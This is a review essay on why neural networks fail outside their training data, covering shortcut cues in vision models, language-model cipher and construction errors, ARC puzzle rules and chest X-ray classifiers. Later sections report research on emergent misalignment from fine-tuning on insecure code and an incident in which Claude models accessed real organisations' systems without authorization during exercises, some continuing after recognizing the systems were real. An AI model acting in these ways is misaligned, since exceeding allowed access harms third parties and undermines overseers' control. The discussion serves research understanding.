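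Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, as though colour mattered more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. They traced the behaviour to the agents' use of one particular channel of the image's red, green and blue channels. Retraining with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred, so someone who studied only one agent might have mistaken an effect of its seed for a general preference for colour.

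### Cues that people cannot see

Besides recognizable cues such as shape, texture, background and coins, networks can rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from a picture step by step, keeping those that mattered most to the network's answer. Networks trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 often remained highly confident when 95% of the pixels were gone, even though the remaining pixels looked to people like scattered dots.

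Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the leftover pixels alone, to check whether the original networks were merely behaving erratically on pictures with most of their pixels missing, which are nothing like their training data. The new networks classified the leftover pixels of test pictures almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole pictures, so those pixels did carry information about the label, at least within CIFAR-10. The researchers call reliance on such fragments overinterpretation. A good test score does not rule it out, because the fragments predict the label in the test set too.

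Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change cues that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the examples as a malfunction.

Their definitions make the idea precise. Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1, and let φ(X) be a number that a network computes from the picture, scaled so that its average is zero. This number is a useful feature if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

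E[Y φ(X)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the same is true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of Y φ(X + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers can learn from patterns people cannot see. They altered each training picture slightly so that a trained network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the pictures looked wrongly labelled, such as dogs marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10 it was about 63% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the visible contents of the training pictures had no connection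 with their labels, the new network must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned applied to ordinary pictures.

Not all adversarial examples work like this. In a reply called *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fooled a network just as well, but networks trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers whether non-robust features, which are useful to networks but invisible to people, are real properties that human senses miss or artefacts of how networks process images. Artefacts can also be useful. A lens flare comes from the camera and not from the landscape, but someone could still use it to work out where the sun was. If non-robust features are like that, they may be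 reliable for as long as the processing stays the same but teach people little about cats and dogs. If they are real properties, a network that uses them may be right in a way that people cannot follow.

Researchers can investigate whether non-robust features are real properties of the data or artefacts of one style of training by checking whether other kinds of learner can use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. This suggests that the features are artefacts, but it isn't decisive, because a real property might also be useful for one task and useless for another.

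In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), Timo Freiesleben examines the common belief that networks must develop human concepts to do complex tasks. He concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence is against the idea that individual units each store one concept. This supports the earlier warning that people may have no name for the cue a network uses.

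### Predicting a shortcut beforehand

A sceptic could object that this explains failures only in hindsight. After a network calls a cat an elephant, anyone can say that it relied on texture, and they could have said shape if it had instead called an elephant-shaped cat an elephant. With enough cues to choose from, people can find one to fit any error, just as they can always find some difference between training and deployment after a failure.

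The experiments answer part of this objection. ResNet-50's preference for texture, measured on one set of images, implied that a network trained on images without informative texture should behave differently, and it did. But the evidence is weaker for predictions about general performance. Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-trained network performed better under most kinds of distortion and attributed this to its use of shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later studies which indicate that stylized training images can make a network more robust whether or not its shape bias is responsible, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

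Kim and colleagues also compared preferences on the old conflict images with accuracy on ImageNet. Among networks with the same architecture but different training, a stronger texture preference went with higher accuracy, but among different architectures with the same training, the more accurate networks preferred shape. On Kim and colleagues' own images, shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Because the old score's relationship to accuracy depends on which networks are compared, it is a poor basis for a forecast, although accuracy on ImageNet isn't the same as performance after a shift.

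A more demanding test is to predict which cue a network will learn before anyone trains it. The best-known basis for such a prediction is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. In training, each half predicted the label perfectly. Telling 0 from 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck, so simplicity bias predicts that a network will use the digit.

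That is what happened. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomly replaced the digits in the test pictures, but hardly changed when they randomly replaced the vehicles. It was predictable that the networks would not use the vehicles, even though they could have learned to tell them apart.

Predicting which cue a network will rely on is harder when the simpler cue is also the less reliable one. Suppose we reverse the numbers in the cow and camel example, so that the shape agrees with the label in 95% of photographs and the background in 90%. The shape is now the better predictor of the label. If a network still relied on the background, its inductive bias would have outweighed that difference in reliability, and we could not have predicted its failure on the beach from the training distribution alone.

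In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made artificial data with two cues. They separately varied how well each cue predicted the label and how available it was, meaning how easily a network could extract it from the input, for instance because it was larger. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mostly followed the more predictive cue. A network with even one hidden layer between input and output relied too heavily on the more available cue.

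These results make the construal account falsifiable, at least where researchers can measure a cue's availability without looking at the failure. One way to measure it is to train a network on each cue alone and record how quickly it learns. If, when both cues were present, networks regularly relied on the one that was less predictive and slower to learn, the account's predictions would be wrong.

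With real photographs, this procedure covers only the cues that someone thought to separate, which would not have included the leftover pixels in CIFAR-10. It also requires a measure of what is simple for a network, not for a person. A cat's outline seems simpler to a person than the detail of its fur, so a forecast based on human judgment would have wrongly predicted that the networks of 2018 relied on outlines. Likewise, a bright coin in CoinRun might seem as easy to learn as the end of a level.

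When two cues are about equally available and equally predictive, simplicity does not determine which one a model relies on. The maze agents pursued different objects depending on the random seed, so a developer had to test a particular agent to know which object it would pursue.

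## How language models read prompts and training examples

Language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. People then use prompts to give them other tasks, such as translation or programming. A model may get such a task wrong because similar text was rare in its training data, or because it interpreted the prompt differently than the person intended. These causes are harder to tell apart with text than with pictures, because the instructions are also part of the model's input.

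### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived three predictions from the way language models learn. A model should be more accurate when a task is common in its training text, when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, and when the input is a likely one. This should hold even if a fixed rule determines the answer, so that probability ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. These are some of GPT-4's results:

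| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | likely answer: 51% | unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | likely answer: 97% | unlikely answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | most common version: 42% | rare version: 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | likely input: 21% | unlikely input: 11% |

In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

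A model that combined two cues, the letters of the cipher and the plausibility of the answer, would make errors like this. Suppose that, judging by the letters alone, the right word is 9 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong word is 19 times as common at that point in a sentence. The odds are then 19 to 9 in favour of the wrong word, just as they favoured a camel when a cow-like shape appeared in a desert. If the right word is also the common one, both cues point to it and the model is unlikely to go wrong.

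A switch from likely to unlikely answers is a covariate shift, and it would not have harmed a model that had learned the cipher's rule exactly. The rarity of a message therefore helps predict when GPT-4 will fail, and GPT-4's reliance on plausibility helps predict what it will write instead.

A year later, the same group tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step, on these tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

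High scores could hide a remaining difference between common and rare tasks, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also did better on shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except when the answer was very likely. Even where accuracy was equal, as with the acronyms, o1 sometimes produced far more text before answering when the task was rare.

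McCoy and colleagues think these results fit their approach, since o1 was trained to reason but probably also to predict words. Their approach is hard to refute because it accommodates both the improvement and the remaining weakness, though it would have counted against the approach if o1 had done better on the rare versions.

Better instructions can improve a model's performance on tasks that were rare in its training data. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for writing instructions automatically, and reports that it improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions covered what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could do more than they showed with a bare prompt. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-preview from September 2024, so none of these scores describes the best current systems.

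### Familiar steps in new combinations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the distributional explanation to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They hypothesize that this works to the extent that the problems resemble the training data. To measure the difference, they use the total variation distance Δ, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. They then state an upper limit on the risk in use:

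R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here R̂_train is the average loss on n training cases, B is the largest possible loss, and the limit is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The formula gives the hypothesis little support. For an error rate, B is 1, so the limit is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.5, and an upper limit never implies that a model will fail. The square-root term is also valid only if the model was chosen before seeing the training cases. The predictor that memorized papayas is a counterexample to the formula when n is large, because it failed on new papayas without any shift.

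Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one. The edit distance in the table measures how much of the output would have to change to be correct.

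| Operations in the test | Entirely correct outputs | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same pairs as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New pairs of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Pairs of a familiar and a new operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| New operations only | 0% | 0.30 |

Almost no outputs were correct even at the mildest shift. But, as the hypothesis predicts, the edit distance kept rising as the tests moved further from the training data.

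The wrong outputs followed a pattern. Some models trained only on problems that replaced the letters and then moved the first one to the end. When the test reversed the order, they got every final string right and every intermediate string wrong. APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order, so the models probably carried out the steps in the order used in training. Other models trained on every pair of steps except two replacements in a row. On that pair, they got the intermediate string right and almost every final string wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar pair from training. With APPLE, that would mean writing NCCYR and then CCYRN, when a second replacement should have restored APPLE.

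According to this explanation, the models treated an unfamiliar problem as a particular familiar one, which is already a construal. The distance between the distributions gives us reason to expect errors, and we can predict which errors from the familiar problem the models substituted.

Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but some of these tests don't support so strong a claim. If a model sees only one order of operations in training, it can ignore the part of the problem that specifies the order and do just as well there. If a problem names an operation by a label that never appeared in training, a person could not carry it out either. The new pairs of familiar operations are a fairer test, and the models failed it. But they generally adapted quickly when given a tiny amount of data from the new task, about 0.015%, much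 as a few randomly placed coins helped the agent in CoinRun.

### Sentences with the same form and different meanings

"He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" have the same grammatical pattern. The hammering made the metal flat, but the apples were already fresh when I bought them. Linguists call a pattern paired with its meaning a construction, so these sentences use two different constructions that share a form.

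*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test how language models interpret sentences. Each model received a sentence and classified another statement as following from it or contradicting it. One set of 435 items used common constructions with unusual words, such as "I brushed my hair smooth". Another 99 items used less common constructions that have the same form as common ones.

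| | Common constructions, unusual words | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| o1-preview | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the figures for people are rates of agreement among the researchers, who revised the statements in the larger set until agreement reached 90%. The 0.90 for o1 comes from only part of that set. Each score in the right-hand column is based on 99 items, so it has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Even so, the drops of 30 points for GPT-4o and 44 points for o1 are too large to be due to chance.

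A low score can come from guessing as well as from misreading the sentences. The researchers wrote contrasting statements about the sentences. For one about an emperor who buried scholars alive, the statements were that the scholars were alive before the burial and that burying them caused them to become alive. A model that always read this form the same way as the sentence about hammered metal would get both wrong and score 0. A model that guessed between "follows" and "contradicts" would score about 0.5. A score of 0.46 could come from guessing or from misreading about half of the sentences.

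Individual errors are better evidence of misreading. GPT-4o judged that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicted the statement that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase. That answer makes sense if the sentence means that buying the apples made them fresh. Putting three worked examples in the prompt, taken from the researchers' own data on constructions, raised GPT-4o's score from 0.88 to 0.96 on the common constructions but left it at 0.57 on the others, which include sentences like this one.

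Scivetti and colleagues attribute the drop to frequency, so their explanation is also a distributional one. Without access to the training data, they assumed that the "hammered flat" construction is common in it, especially with the verb "make", and that the "bought fresh" construction is less common. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the models handled rare words in common constructions well. Testing equally rare constructions that have no common lookalike would help. Models should do badly on those too if rarity is the cause, but better if the errors come from confusing one construction with another.

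### The rules behind solved puzzles

Researchers can also find out how a model construes a problem by asking it for the rule it used. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many people treat high scores on ARC as a sign of humanlike abstract reasoning.

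Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this assumption with ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle is about one concept, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked the models for the rule as well as the finished grid, and compared the models' rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

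In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and return the second smallest, which happens to give the right answer.

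Colours have numbers here because the models received the grids as digits, one for each colour. In the designers' construal, the digits are arbitrary labels, but some of the models' rules treated them as quantities. The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
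| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

By the usual score, o3 did slightly better than people, though it used the intended rule less often. The comparison of rules is uncertain because, for about another 19% of the grids people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the share of unintended rules among people's correct grids would be about 26%, close to o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so digits could not have misled them.

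A model may state a different rule from the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. The stated rules are therefore useful evidence of the rules used, though different rules can produce the same grid.

The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received pictures instead of digits, partly because they had trouble seeing the grid rather than understanding the puzzle. Of o3's answers, 29.2% of the grids were correct, but 40.0% of the rules were the intended ones. Test scores can therefore also understate how often a model construes a puzzle correctly.

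In a preliminary experiment on ARC itself, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2%, and in a repeat it fell from 80.8% to 67.1%. They concluded that the model had adapted too closely to digits. The drop could mean that grids of symbols are rare in training, or that the model had been using the digits' numerical size, which symbols lack. A conflict test like the ones for vision would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could keep the digits but assign them so that a rule based on their size fits the examples and fails on the new grid.

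*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply a rule consistently, using 1,600 puzzles generated for the study, with ten test grids each. The most accurate openly available model tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids in as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63.5% accuracy always solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none, it would solve all ten in 63.5% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent, it would do so in about 1%. The true figure lies between these, so in many puzzles the models' rules, or their attempts to apply them, worked on some grids and failed on others.

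Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar activity even when they belonged to different concepts. An independent annotator who chose from the list of sixteen concepts picked the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles, but people might not group the puzzles by concept without the list. A puzzle that recolours whatever is inside a box involves both recolouring and containment, so either category fits. The activity shows what a model encodes, but not whether the model relies on it.

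### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It allows a more precise test of construal because researchers can keep the answers in those examples similar and change only the apparent reason for giving them.

In a 2025 experiment summarized in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts. The effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, for example, as material for a class.

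On the construal account, the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code depends on what the code suggests about the assistant who wrote it. An assistant that slips flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, whereas one that supplies them for a lesson is being helpful. This would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code written for a class was harmless. The loss of earlier safety training cannot explain this by itself.

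A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that an assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful assistant adds an unrequested flaw in 1% of programs, and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them the odds are about 25 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of assistant would supply them equally often, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 that the assistant is helpful.

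Nobody has shown that fine-tuning carries out such a calculation. But if it has a similar effect, giving a model a reason for bad behaviour during training should limit what else the model learns from that behaviour. Two papers from October 2025 describe a method based on this idea, called inoculation prompting.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure-code examples preceded by a standing instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. When the instruction was removed after fine-tuning, the model very rarely showed the broader misbehaviour.

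However, the model had still learned to misbehave. The instruction "You are evil" brought the behaviour back fairly easily. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and so did "You write secure code". If the model had responded to what these instructions mean, "secure" and "insecure" should have had opposite effects, so a mention of writing code seems to have been part of the cue. The experiment therefore supports construal in the behavioural sense (which inputs a model treats alike) more than it supports the idea that the model understood why the assistant wrote the code.

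The other paper, subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a theory of how strong the effect should be. A simplified version is

change without the instruction = k × (T − E)

T is the level of a trait that the training feedback favours, and E is the level that the instruction brings out before training. The difference, T − E, is the amount training still has to add while the instruction is present. The constant k is the share of that change that carries over when the instruction is absent.

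Suppose we score the brevity of answers from 0 to 100. A model starts at 20, and the training feedback favours 70. Without any instruction, training would move the model to 70. If an instruction to be brief raises the score to 65, training adds only 5 points, and with k = 0.8 the model ends up at 24 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction raises the score to 90, training lowers it by 20 points, and the model ends up at 4 without the instruction, less brief than at the start.

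The researchers tested the theory on 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. In one case, the feedback favoured answers that were both playful and brief, but they wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When they told the model to be brief during training, it kept almost all of the playfulness and became hardly any briefer. In another case, the instruction was too strong and the effect reversed, as the formula predicts. They also found cases they describe as negative inoculation. The method therefore depends on the choice of instruction, and success with brevity in a small experiment is weak evidence about more dangerous traits.

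### The prompt as part of the input

A defender of the distributional account can reply to all of these fine-tuning experiments that the prompt is part of the input x, so adding "for a class" to the requests changes the training distribution. Two models with different training data behaved differently, as the account would lead one to expect. The account allows what a model learns to depend on the prompts as well as the answers.

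The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why this particular change mattered so much. If the fine-tuning data contains none of the general questions on which one model misbehaved and the other did not, the distance Δ between the data and those questions is 1, the highest possible value. This is true whether or not the code is for a class, so Δ is the same for both models.

A better measure would count a few words about a class as a large change and a long paraphrase of the same request as a small one. One could build it by checking which prompts produce similar activity inside the model. The measure would then include the model's construal, leaving little to dispute about this case except what to investigate. A developer who thinks in terms of distributions will collect more varied examples, while one who thinks in terms of construal will look at what the existing examples imply and perhaps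 reword the requests.

The construal account also risks being circular, because anyone can say after a fine-tuning run that the model took its examples to be the work of a malicious assistant. The theory of inoculation prompting avoids this because E comes from the model before fine-tuning. In the small experiment, how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before fine-tuning predicted the effect of training with that instruction.

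### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model's construal of its situation can have consequences outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened.

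According to Anthropic, the models at first took the real systems to be parts of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence against the prompt. The three models involved then behaved differently as signs of the truth appeared:

| Model | What it took the systems to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Eventually real, but in two runs also part of the exercise | Continued |
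| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly real at one point, then simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 cited the 2026 date shown on the systems as one reason for concluding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic does not explain why, but a model trained mostly on text from earlier years might well treat such a date as a sign of a simulation. If so, the passage of time, an ordinary distribution shift, contributed to a mistaken construal.

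Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models did their assigned task while mistaken about where they were. This account fits the research model best, since it stopped when its construal changed. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognized that the systems were real and carried on in all four runs. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that real systems were part of the challenge, which means that how it construed the task mattered, as well as how it construed the systems. Anthropic also concedes that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

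The evidence for these beliefs is mainly the models' written reasoning, as described by Anthropic, the company that made them. Anthropic warns that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. It was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had included a statement that they had internet access. Researchers could test this by running the same exercises in a properly sealed copy of the environment, with and without that statement.

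## Telling the explanations apart in one case: chest X-ray classifiers

Researchers have tested chest X-ray classifiers at new hospitals, on altered images and with revised labels, so we can compare the three explanations on the same facts. In the best-known studies, networks detected pneumonia or COVID-19 well in images from the sources that supplied their training data and less well in images from elsewhere, partly because they relied on features that identified the hospital or the machine. Those networks date from 2018 and 2020 and are now outdated, but the same questions about evidence still apply.

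### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They also tested the networks on images from a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

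| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana. Yet it scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could rank patients well just by recognizing the hospital. If the test images had the same rates as the full data, about 92% of those with pneumonia and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai. A score that recorded only the hospital would then have an AUC of

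(1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861. Recognizing the source would have been far less useful in Indiana, because all the images came from the same hospital group and only 1.0% had a pneumonia label.

A separate network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

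To test whether the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and both Indiana figures have a margin of about 0.09 either way.

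Similar cues exist within one hospital. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

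### COVID-19 and the source of the images

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; published in a journal in 2021) examined a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, many developers took images with COVID-19 from one collection and images without it from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 NIH images without the disease and 408 images with it that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Knowing which collection a training image came from was enough to determine its label.

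The networks lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the original dataset, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and an image without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the image without the disease and fell to less than a two-hundredth of their original value for the other. Of 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect when swapped. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds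 by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond to such cues, but not how often the cues determined the prediction.

The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it. The generator altered the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label.

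*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in datasets instead of in finished classifiers. Detectors that responded only to sharpness or contrast could separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Whether newer models do the same

Medical foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images and then used for many tasks, still encode where an X-ray came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using these models' internal features identified the scanner's manufacturer among 15 with 85.7% accuracy and the institution among 37 with 46.6%. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) studied models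 that link X-rays to text and could recover from them the folder an image was filed in. Removing this information lowered accuracy on the medical task. The evidence from this second paper is weaker because nobody has verified that the folders correspond to hospitals.

Refitting the last layer of the bird classifier showed that a model can encode information without relying on it, so a model that encodes the hospital may not rely on it either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about medical models and recommends changing the suspected cue while preserving the medical content. It also warns against forcing a model to ignore scanners and hospitals altogether, because they may be related to how ill the patients are.

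*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds a single disease finding to an existing X-ray, so that researchers can check whether a classifier wrongly reports other findings. Adding these images to the training data largely corrected such errors. The retrained classifier still reported pneumonia too often in images with an added lung mass. It also tended to miss one finding when another was present, because each generated image had only one finding added.

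Newer models therefore still contain the information that misled the older ones, and some still rely on shortcuts between diseases. None of these results measures how many wrong diagnoses hospital marks cause in current clinical use.

### The three explanations applied to the case

The map metaphor is most helpful for tracing the steps between a patient and a label. A machine takes an image of the chest, a radiologist describes the image in a report, and software turns the report into a label. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the NIH or Indiana used. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from the labelling. As with the use of cost as a proxy for need, a model could match these labels and still be a poor guide to who is ill. However, the metaphor gives no reason to expect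 that a metal token would affect the model's predictions.

Distribution shift accounts well for the pneumonia network's scores. Someone who knew only the rates of pneumonia could have predicted that recognizing the hospital would help on the pooled test and not on the Indiana test, but not whether the network would learn to do it. If the network had used only the lungs, the same change in the data would have affected its scores much less.

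Construal concerns how the networks used the available cues. The designers combined two collections, which made the source of an image as good a cue as the disease. The COVID-19 networks learned to construe one collection's markers as a sign of illness. The evidence is direct, because changing a marker changed the networks' output. For the pneumonia networks the evidence is indirect, because Zech and colleagues varied the rates of disease but did not alter the images.

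### Checks that separate them

The map metaphor alone predicts little, so in the table below the map explanation means that the labels leave out something that matters. "Shift" means that frequencies differ, and leaves open which cues a model uses. "Construal" means that the model relies on a particular mark that identifies the hospital.

| Check | Map: the labels are poor | Shift | Construal: the model relies on a mark |
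|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same hospital | Same score against the same kind of label | Same score if patients and machines are the same | Same score while the mark still goes with the disease |
| Data from another hospital | Score changes if the labels there mean something else | Lower score, especially where the data differ most | Lower score where the mark no longer goes with the disease |
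| Masking or swapping the mark | No prediction | No prediction | The answer changes with the mark |
| Retraining with different random seeds | Similar drop for every copy | Similar drop for every copy | The drop may vary with each copy's reliance on the mark |
| Adding data from the new hospital | Helps if the new labels are better | Helps | Helps if the new data separate the mark from the disease |
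| Auditing the labels | Correcting them removes much of the drop | Removes the drop only if the hospitals labelled differently | The drop remains |

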